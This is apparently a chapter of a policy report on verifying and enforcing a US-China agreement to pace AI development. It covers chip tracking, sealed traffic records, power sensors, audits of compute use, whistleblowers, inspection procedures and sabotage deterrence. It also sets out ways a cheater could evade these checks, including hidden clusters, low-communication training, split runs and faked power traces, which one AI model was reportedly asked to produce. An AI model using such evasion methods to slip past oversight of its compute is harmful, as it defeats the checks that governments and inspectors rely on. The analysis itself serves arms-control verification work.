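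METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help other developers progress faster. Evidence of how fast a company is improving often also shows how it is doing so. The terms of the assessment still let METR say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The same rule would be useful for international inspectors.

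*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for publishing more information, including how compute, data and model design relate to capability. According to the paper, this is likely to have little effect on the balance between the United States and China, because most frontier companies in both countries probably understand the industry-wide figures already. But companies may understand industry averages without knowing a particular competitor's methods.

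A Chinese official who read METR's report could reasonably infer that Anthropic had sped up and had methods worth hiding. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes as much progress in seven months as it used to make in 14. Knowing this might make Beijing more willing to negotiate or, as the race models suggest, less careful. The official could not learn from the report how much compute the company used, or whether there was another American project that METR had never visited.

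The official would also have little reason to trust METR, an American nonprofit that works inside the company with its permission. Gyges (2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) doubts its independence even from an American point of view, because some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and Anthropic can revoke its access. Coe and Vaynman see a neutral monitor as one way around the trade-off, if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. METR does not meet that standard for Beijing. China has nothing similar to offer in return; Asia Society finds that it lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI.

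### Making the research public

Plan A would end most of this secrecy. Companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but keep model weights and some training data inside guarded data centers. Anyone could rent chips there and run experiments on the newest models.

The Plan A team favors openness mainly because it would help governments make better decisions. Without it, a regulator judging a new training method would rely on experts from the company that profits from it. If the evidence were public, academics, rival companies and courts could check the company's claims. Companies would also have less reason to race for secret methods. Today a developer might give up readable reasoning in its models, which helps people catch misbehavior, for fear that a competitor will do so first. If rivals could copy the new method at once, the developer would gain little from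 switching. An open training record would also make it harder for a company or a president to build secret loyalties into a model. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* rejects much of the plan but still welcomes broad public knowledge of how companies train AI.

Publication also removes part of the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors cannot steal methods that are already public. But it does not protect the locations of data centers, and a covert project could download the methods too. The team guesses very roughly that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. It guesses that 47 percent would leak if researchers worked inside a secure site and auditors released edited reports, with most of the leaks coming from researchers going home, and that 14 percent would leak if nobody could leave or send messages. The team accepts the leaks because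 it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. It would also slow the discovery of new methods so that there is less to leak.

Openness could also discourage some safety research, since companies might avoid tests that would embarrass them publicly. The hardest obstacle is that the leading companies would lose very valuable property and the United States would lose much of its lead. It would keep its advantage in compute, but a covert Chinese project would start with American methods, leaving less time to respond. Full publication therefore makes sense for the leading power only once inspectors can account for nearly all of both countries' chips, as they do in Plan A. Until then, American companies could publish their safety research and test methods and keep the rest secret. The edited reports are a poor compromise, because the team estimates they would leak more than two thirds as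 much as full publication, with much less public scrutiny.

### Proving one fact at a time

A government can sometimes prove a single fact and reveal almost nothing else, as with the sensor at the missile factory. For AI, the basic tool is a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, and changing one digit of the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

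Suppose China wants to check that an American data center did only the work it declared. A device on the center's network cables records the traffic between chips, and Chinese inspectors receive a digital fingerprint of each of the year's 10,000 records. The records stay in the building. At the end of the year, the inspectors pick 300 at random. In a room with no outside connection, a computer compares each record with its fingerprint, then repeats the calculation to see whether it matches what the company declared. The inspectors learn only whether each record passed.

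The company cannot rewrite a record, because the fingerprint would no longer match, and it does not know in advance which records the inspectors will pick. If it lied about 1 percent of all the records, the inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false record. If it lied about only ten, the chance would fall to 26 percent, but ten records cover less than nine hours of work.

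*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design of this kind. It separates the fast machines that repeat calculations from simple, secure devices that make the fingerprints and control what leaves the room, so the two countries would not need a chip that both trust. The same approach could support other claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of proving that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests.

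Sealed records don't cover traffic that bypassed the recorder or data centers that nobody declared. *Verification for International AI Governance* explains that a state can easily show that something exists but struggles to show that something does not. Inspectors can reduce this problem by accounting for as many chips as possible, which leaves fewer for a covert project.

Zero-knowledge proofs depend less on site visits. They show mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules, without revealing the data that went into it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's CISS, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. Proving a whole frontier training run this way is still impractical.

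Confidential computing uses chips that hide data, even from the machine's owner, while processing it. Lawfare describes a pilot by OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, and considers the approach ready for use at scale. It may be ready for use between allies, but Beijing would have to trust an American chip, or Washington a Chinese one, unless they developed and checked the hardware together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies verification research as one of the more suitable subjects for such joint work.

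Before any agreement exists, companies could start publishing a fingerprint of the records from each training run. They would first add a long random number to the file so that nobody could discover its contents by testing guesses. Rivals would learn almost nothing from the fingerprint. If a later treaty required both countries to declare their past training runs, inspectors could at least confirm that nobody had rewritten the records since the fingerprint was published.

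## Checking that the other side complies

With sealed records, inspectors can confirm that a data center did only the work its owner declared, but first they have to know that the data center exists. They would therefore find the chips, confirm what the chips are doing, and then look for research that the agreement forbids. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this, which they call layers:

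| Layer | How it works | How ready it is | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip records what it runs | Simple forms are common, but a state could probably get around them | Everything the chip does |
| Network taps | A device copies the traffic between chips for later checks | Needs development | Code, data and models, if the device leaks |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Needs development | The size and timing of the work, and samples of it |
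| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Ready | Whatever the informant knows |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Ready | Slips about methods |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use | Whatever the agencies find |

Baker and colleagues think each of the six layers, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. But a government that keeps its staff loyal and silent undermines the last three at once.

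The layers also suit high compute caps better than low ones. Baker and colleagues designed them for large-scale work, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. In training, an H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 40 percent of its peak. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, needs only about 320 H100s for three months. Enforcing that cap would therefore require checks on much smaller clusters than Baker and colleagues had in mind. A cap of 10^25 FLOP fits their methods better, because a run of that size would take 3,200 H100s over the same period.

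### Finding the chips

AI chips can be traced because few companies make them and few can afford many of them. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centers would all register with their government and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell. Scott Alexander defends these rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares them to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies also register and submit to inspections, and guesses that the chip rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

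Some checks of this kind already exist. In January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration told chipmakers to identify their customers and to make sure those customers identified theirs. An outside laboratory also has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

A register works best when a few companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If inspectors accounted for every chip those five own, they could miss 5 percent of everyone else's and still know where 98.5 percent of the total was. Inspectors also have to look beyond the companies that build frontier models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of what was running worldwide,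 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Records fail when a buyer lies about where the chips are going. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Customs records can reveal some of this trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Comparing two countries' customs records is possible today and reveals almost no sensitive information, but it shows only that something crossed the border, often a year or more afterward.

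To check the register, inspectors have to visit. They would compare the serial numbers on the racks with the list, attach seals and return without warning. They could check a sample instead of every chip. If 0.1 percent of a large site's declared chips were missing, checking 3,000 serial numbers at random would reveal the gap about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors would also need to check scrapped chips, since an owner could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. Such visits could start now, without new technology. But the host country would reveal the building's layout, its suppliers and its exact stock of chips, which is more than many governments want a rival to know.

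A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is. The server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A chip that a customer registered in Malaysia and then sent to Inner Mongolia could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly.

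A location check reveals only a chip's general region and does not require a visit. But a government that extracted the chip's key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Governments have more time and better laboratories than smugglers do, so location checks are more useful against smuggling than against a determined state.

Inspectors could instead search for secret buildings, with satellites for example, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. A developer can spread a training run over several ordinary-looking sites, and a building is easier to disguise than a large purchase of chips. As a deliberate worst case, *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report discussed earlier, assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover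 small sites too. The largest decentralized training run so far, however, was about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten.

For now, the same limit keeps governments from secretly training a frontier model on phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could borrow that many in secret. At current growth, the world's output of consumer devices would reach twice today's level in the mid-2030s. If output were heading for that level, the plan would limit and tax the devices or redesign their chips so that they could not train AI.

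### How much could stay hidden

Even careful tracking misses some chips, and those could be enough for a large training run. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 98.5 percent of them. The other 300,000 can together do 1.2 × 10^20 useful operations per second. If one developer controlled them all, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just under ten days. That run would be 100 times larger than the MIRI draft's cap allows.

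The 20 million figure is Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million of which were in operation. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) summarizes Epoch's finding that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). At that pace, the total would be about 60 million by early December 2026, or 50 to 73 million across the interval. This is a projection, and nobody has published a count for that date. Epoch builds its totals from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates for five chip designers, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An inspectorate aiming for accuracy within 1.5 percent would need the manufacturers' own lists.

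The next table shows what different remainders would mean. The power figures assume two thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, because The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same work.

| What stays untracked | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Power needed |
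|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world total at the end of 2025 | 300,000 | 10 days | 200 megawatts |
| 1.5% of the world total now | 900,000 | 3 days | 600 megawatts |
| 1.5% of China's share now | 90,000 | 32 days | 60 megawatts |
| 0.1% of the world total now | 60,000 | 48 days | 40 megawatts |

The second and third rows differ by a factor of ten because China has only about a tenth of the world's compute. To hide 1.5 percent of the world's chips, China would have to hide 15 percent of its own, while the United States would have to hide only about 2 percent. A treaty should therefore set the required accuracy for each country separately. A single worldwide figure could look excellent while leaving a large share of chips unaccounted for in China, the one place that worries Washington.

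The figure of 98.5 percent comes from Alexander's essay introducing Plan A and also appears in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary. In its own analysis of covert projects, the Plan A team estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, started a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. On that estimate, inspectors could track between 98.6 and 99.9 percent, so Alexander's figure is slightly below the pessimistic end of the range. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

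The record of smuggling suggests that the range may be optimistic. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips, 290,000, is about 1.5 percent of all such chips sold by the end of 2025, and the high estimate is more than five times as large. But smugglers were hiding from American export officials, and many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers that China could declare without embarrassment if a treaty forgave the smuggling. The United States would have to decide whether finding the chips mattered more than punishing old violations.

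A covert project needs chips for experiments as well as for a training run, and it would have far fewer than the legal projects. In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. In one version of the scenario, a covert project has 500,000, so the legal projects together would have 200 times as much compute for research. The covert project could still copy any new method that leaked or that companies published, but it couldn't copy the extra compute. This is another reason Plan A relies on larger training runs for progress.

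The same hidden cluster would be more dangerous during a long halt than under an agreement that lets AI advance slowly, such as Plan A in *AI 2040*. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the team wrote that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A. But if the rest of the world stopped work for a decade, the project might make its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and come within a few years of automating AI research. A slow-development agreement can therefore work with less accurate tracking than a halt.

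A project of this size would leave traces. It would need cooling, replacement chips, and skilled people whose absence colleagues might notice. It would also need 600 megawatts of electricity, about an eighth of what New York City uses. One participant in the discussion expected most chips to fail after about five years, which would gradually reduce the computing power of a project that could not buy new ones. He also put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 percent. That figure is a guess, as are most claims about detection, because undiscovered projects cannot be studied. Members of the Plan A team disagreed while writing the analysis, and they list covert projects among the subjects that most need further research.

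### Confirming what the chips are doing

Training a model and answering customers' questions both consist largely of multiplying numbers, so an inspector cannot tell them apart by looking at a rack of chips. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check first that the declared work, including any safety tests, happened as declared, and then that it accounts for all the computing the chips could have done.

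The second check has to be precise. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 useful operations. If inspectors could account for only 90 percent of that, the remaining 10 percent would be enough for a training run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Features built into the chips could leave the smallest margin of error. Secure boot, which many computers already have, lets a chip start only with approved software. Combined with confidential computing, it could make a chip keep a trustworthy log of what it ran, and inspectors would analyze that log without seeing the model or the data. But China would need to know that Nvidia had not left itself a way to forge the logs. Engineers could publish a chip's design and scan finished chips to check that they match it, but researchers have yet to develop a reliable way to do this. Countries might also have to replace chips they already own.

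Network taps avoid some of this because the two countries can build the recording device together and attach it to existing chips. The sealed traffic records described earlier require this device and a small cluster that both sides have secured for re-running samples. Researchers still have to show that recorded traffic can prove a cluster ran the claimed work and nothing else. The strongest versions also need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

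Re-running the same work can give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated, because chips round off numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which thousands of small steps finish. A cheater could therefore pass off a discrepancy as rounding. Software that keeps the order the same solves this problem. DeepSeek reports almost no slowdown from using it in production training, and Thinking Machines, an American developer, reports a slowdown of about 5 percent.

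Analog sensors are the least intrusive of the three hardware methods, because a power meter on the outside of a rack reveals nothing about the code. Inspectors use the power readings to estimate how much computing took place, compare the estimate with the declared work, and re-run samples of that work. The method needs good models of how much power each kind of work should draw, which do not yet exist for this purpose.

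The pattern of power readings over time is also easy to manipulate. One researcher asked an AI model to train a small network so that its power use would trace the outline of a reclining man. The model did a decent job, and the training was real. Inspectors should therefore rely more on a site's total energy use, which is harder to disguise, than on patterns in the readings.

None of these methods shows that a rule is worth having. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors might prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain level on a test, without showing that it is safe.

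### The dispute over Plan A's compute checks

Plan A would let some data centers run existing models but not train new ones, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. An outside reviewer examined the proposed checks in 2026 and discussed them with a member of the Plan A team. Their exchange is the most specific public test of the plan so far, but its numbers are rough because the reviewer claims no expertise and took several figures from ChatGPT.

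The reviewer's goal was to slow secret training at these sites a thousandfold. If 0.1 percent of the world's chips are hidden, slowing it further would help little, because a cheater would then do better to use the hidden chips.

Plan A's first check is to remove the cables of the fast internal network that racks of chips use to exchange updates constantly during training. The network that carries questions and answers would stay. The reviewer pointed out that this second network is nearly as fast, so inspectors would also have to limit it, perhaps to 10 megabytes per second for each rack. Sending one full update of a model with a trillion weights would then take more than a day.

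However, developers are learning to train with far less communication. The reviewer calculated that one such method would reduce the slowdown to about tenfold. So far that method has produced a model with 72 billion weights, using 20 groups of chips, and nobody knows how well it would work with thousands of groups. The speed limit reveals no secrets and hardly affects ordinary customers, so it is worth having even if it slows training by much less than a thousandfold.

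Erasing each rack's memory at regular intervals would make a secret training run lose its progress. In a first test, a wipe that inspectors could verify took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough room for many copies of a frontier model. A team member suggested keeping storage drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to 43 minutes.

Re-running samples is more powerful, but the two sides disagree about who should own the machine that does it. If the inspectors trust the machine, they can examine the code it runs and could learn the host's secrets. Engineers could restrict what leaves the room to about a thousand bits per second, for less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take 250 years to leak, but a page of notes on a new training method would take less than half a minute. The team member agreed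 that this is a problem, but noted that under Plan A companies would publish most of their methods anyway. The problem would be more serious in an agreement that kept methods secret.

The reviewer was more hopeful about zero-knowledge proofs. Experts usually dismiss them for this purpose because proving a calculation takes about a million times as much computing as doing it, but inspectors would need proofs of only a sample. A data center that set aside 0.1 percent of its compute could prove one in every billion tokens (the word fragments a model produces), and it would not know in advance which ones inspectors would choose.

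The team member replied that long conversations might make each proof take 10,000 times more computation, which the reviewer disputed. The reviewer also corrected the original estimate of how much data a cheater could send out before getting caught, from a few gigabytes to tens of terabytes, which is many times the size of a trillion-weight model. The reviewer still considered this acceptable, but a treaty negotiator should not accept it until somebody has shown that a cheater could not use that much data transfer to train a model.

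Both found another idea promising, in which inspectors would use sealed records to confirm that every output came from a small input and a small calculation. Answering a prompt of a million tokens requires about two megabytes of input and a modest amount of computing, while training on a trillion tokens requires about a million times as much of each. Inspectors could therefore rule out a large training run without reading anyone's conversations or seeing the model. The researchers behind the idea still have to show that a cheater could not break a training run into many small pieces.

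All these checks depend on distinguishing running a model from training one, which is getting harder. Developers already train models on text generated by other models. A data center could follow every rule on this list while producing text used to train a model on a hidden cluster. Checks on declared sites therefore cannot replace the search for undeclared chips.

### Checking for forbidden research

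A rule against improving AI is harder to verify than a rule against large training runs, because developing a good idea may take few chips or none. Inspectors can watch the compute that researchers use for experiments, and they can talk to the researchers.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to do the first in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Both work on Plan A, and they published the paper in November as a proposal that American companies could begin without a treaty. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and what code and data went into it. The company would then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable, other research, service to customers, safeguards and idle time. Every two weeks or so, it would publish each category's share, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from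 the harmless categories. An outside auditor would check the figures.

In their invented example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on making AI more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. After a slowdown, the share for making AI more capable falls to 19 percent and the share for customers rises to 51 percent. In the essay that introduced the plan, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the first share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any single detail.

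Companies could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or mislabeling capability research, and Dean and Larsen think the basic version could not withstand this. They argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be at 21 percent, still far below 64 percent. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had up to 4 million H100-equivalents among them at the end of 2025. For a company with a third of that, 6 percent would be 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as in China's Horinger data center.

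Classification is the weakest step. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that they cannot draw a clear line. A method that helps people understand a model's mistakes may also help them build a better one. An auditor from the same country could settle such cases by talking to the engineers. Giving a foreign inspector access would be harder, because the logs list a company's experiments, code and data, and are among its most sensitive documents. The plan therefore suits domestic audits first. Two governments could later exchange their auditors' totals, but each would need some way to check the other's auditors.

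One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubted that regulators could control research at all, and gave a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its model starts to seem smarter, though its test scores hardly change. The American testing office has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has discussed the paper with India's regulator, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, new tests suggest that the method may make models more deceptive, but the president is now dealing with a war and several other disputes. The participant expected rules on research to slow progress by at most a factor of two, and would prefer to control chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines, because they are physical objects.

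The story is invented, but a real regulator can also miss a series of small improvements that add up to a large one. Logs would not help if each improvement looked harmless. According to another participant, Dean has also accepted that publishing research alone will not slow it enough and that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

### Asking the people involved

Whistleblower programs give insiders a private way to report violations, with protection and perhaps a reward. Insiders can reveal hidden chips, false logs and forbidden research, including ideas worked out on a whiteboard that no computer recorded. Governments can set up these programs quickly, and Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state.

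The effect depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose 100 people know about a covert project and each has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 63 percent in the first year and 87 percent within two years. If only 20 people know, the first-year chance is 18 percent. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, but few projects that run tens of thousands of chips could manage with 20 people.

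An informant faces much more danger here than in an ordinary company, because an engineer who tells foreign inspectors about a secret state project may be charged with treason. A treaty could require each country to make such reports legal and to let the informant leave. It should also limit reports to violations of the agreement, so that a rival cannot use the program to collect trade secrets. However, staff would know that a government that intends to cheat might ignore these protections.

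Inspectors can also interview engineers without waiting for anyone to come forward. They question several engineers separately about the same training run, then compare the answers with one another and with the logs. Inventing a consistent story about months of technical work is difficult, especially if inspectors choose whom to question. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a possible aid, but warn that governments could abuse them. In the Plan A scenario, such technology helps both countries become very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but no current technology justifies that confidence. An engineer who answers detailed questions honestly may also reveal how a secret method works.

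Intelligence agencies already monitor AI development in other countries, and they don't need permission to do it. But their findings are hard to use in a dispute, because showing the evidence may expose its source, and other governments can't check a claim without evidence. The American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 showed how much harm a confident mistake can do. Intelligence is most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, which works only if the agreement lets them visit undeclared sites.

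### What could be used today

The Oxford report judges several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Now | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in data centers | No | Maybe |
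| Regulating what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

The fourth row matters most for a compute cap or a pause. Inspectors could already count chips at declared sites, set up whistleblower programs and conduct interviews, and governments could compare trade records. Together, these measures would support an agreement to declare data centers and large chip purchases. They would not show what a data center was computing unless the owner made an obvious mistake or an employee talked.

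Estimates of how long the rest would take vary. The news summary of Plan A gives one to two years for the technology that would let the two countries check each other without trust. The Oxford report predicts that rules on data center computing will become checkable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It proposes installing simple, single-purpose devices in data centers and using a separate data center, verified by both countries, to analyze sensitive records without revealing them. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen unsolved problems, from making tamper-proof enclosures to detecting data designed to fool inspectors. They found a plausible solution to each, but many exist only on paper, and attackers have not yet tried to defeat them.

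Chips that both countries trust will probably take longest, because companies have to design and manufacture them and then replace many of the chips already in use. Network taps and power meters are the better investment for an agreement in the next few years, because engineers can add some versions of them to existing machines.

The two countries have reason to develop these tools together, because neither will trust a device that the other built alone. Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, make this case in the paper the Safe AI Forum published in November. They divide the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, which roughly means having people inspect the work, proving claims about it mathematically, and building checks into the chips and data centers. They say the three methods complement each other and are at different stages of maturity,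 and they want companies and public authorities to join researchers in testing them further.

A first joint test could use a few hundred older chips and an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Each country's engineers would attach the recorder, declare some of their work and hide the rest, while the other side tried to detect what was hidden. Since anyone can already download the model, a leak would reveal nothing valuable. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and organized attempts to break each design, and this test would provide both. It would also produce the first measurements of how often a check misses cheating and how often it wrongly flags an honest operator.

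Negotiators can reach a first agreement before every verification tool is ready. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection. The same article considers a limit on training compute the most straightforward to verify, because data centers and their power supplies are visible. A first agreement could cover the number and location of chips, and commit both countries to a date for deciding whether the recorders work well enough to support a cap. However, testing continued underground after the 1963 ban, and developers would likewise move their effort to whatever the first agreement left unchecked.

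## Enforcing, relaxing and leaving an agreement

When inspectors or spies find signs of a breach, the other government has to decide how to respond, often before it knows what happened. The breach may become decisive if it waits too long, but acting too soon may start a conflict over a clerical error. The two governments also have to agree on how to loosen the limits and how a country may leave. Finke warns that a country is more likely to cheat if an agreement leaves it too little freedom.

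### From suspicion to a finding

Suppose American analysts spot new power lines running to an unregistered building in Inner Mongolia. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Washington would notify Beijing, along with the head of the treaty's agency and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement and at first consists only of the United States and China. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation.

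If Washington is not satisfied with the explanation, it can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approves, China must open the building within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the building and search anyone who leaves. Both governments approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. If the council then finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

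Deciding by consensus weakens the council, because China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites and then block a finding against itself. Washington would learn something from a refusal but might misread it, as it did with Iraq. Inspections would be harder to obstruct if both governments had to object to stop one, but the Pentagon would then have to open its own sites on demand.

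The timetable is also slow compared with how fast a large cluster can finish a run. The periods for explanation and access add up to six days, and the draft's articles on disputes and inspections set no deadline for the council's own decision. A hidden cluster of 900,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days, but one a tenth that size would need about a month, so inspectors could still arrive before it finished.

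### Comparing the responses

Nobody has ever enforced an AI treaty, so the ratings in this table are rough judgments:

| Response | Time to take effect | Risk of war | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Weeks or months | Low at first | Does not stop the violator |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Low | A determined government may accept the cost |
| Cutting the chip supply | Months or years | Moderate | Leaves the violator with the chips it has |
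| Shared control of hardware | Minutes to weeks | Moderate | Cannot reach hidden chips |
| Sabotage or military force | Hours or days, once prepared | High | May only delay the project |

A government can resume development without anyone's permission and without proving its case to others. But the threat to resume is weaker if restarting takes longer. In Gan's model, cooperation ends eight months sooner than in the main example if a restart takes two months. The leading power should therefore keep a research team together during a pause, even though Beijing may see that team as preparation for cheating. Resuming the race is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

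Sanctions have a poor record against governments that want a weapon badly enough. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it stop. Cutting off a violator's supply of chips is more precise, because it keeps an AI project from growing or replacing worn-out machines. But the United States and its allies control most of that supply, so China would need some other way to punish an American breach.

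Shared control of hardware could be the fastest response short of an attack. Scher and colleagues list two options, neither of which their draft requires. Each government could hold a kill switch that permanently shuts down the other's declared clusters, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. If licenses lasted a month, a country that lost its partner's approval would have at most a month of computing left. Either option works against a country that openly breaks the agreement with declared chips, but not against a covert project whose chips never had the locks. A hacker who gained control of the switches could also shut down much of a country's economy.

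### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states prevent a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. The three call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expected its rivals to wreck any attempt at superintelligence would have little reason to try. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities.

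Countries may end up restraining each other's AI projects through sabotage or the threat of it, even if nobody plans it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this a possible default and cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic program and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's projects.

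Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, assume, as *The Manhattan Trap* does, that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other. They expect superintelligence to come through an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research. This would probably take months or years, so rivals would have time to notice and disrupt it. They also consider AI projects easy to damage, because the data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most companies have weak security, and the chip supply is fragile.

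Critics doubt that rivals would know when to carry out sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI takes over research gradually, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Waiting until AI has fully automated research would leave almost no time to respond. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) finds that reliable observation is harder than they admit.

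Sabotage may also do too little damage. A developer whose training run fails can resume from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to an essay from MIRI. In role-playing exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try to continue.

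A formula for nuclear war in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps to show how strong the threat would have to be. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

[I + (1 − π) × D]/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is the cost of attacking and D is the damage from retaliation. The same arithmetic applies to a state deciding whether to race, if π is the chance that its project survives sabotage, I is the project's cost and D is any punishment beyond losing the project. Suppose I is 1 and sabotage succeeds 90 percent of the time. With no further punishment, racing pays if the prize is worth more than 10. If the punishment is 50, the prize has to be worth more than 460. A government that hopes to dominate the world could easily value success at more than ten times the cost of the project. To deter it, rivals might have to threaten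 targets that have nothing to do with AI, which makes war more likely.

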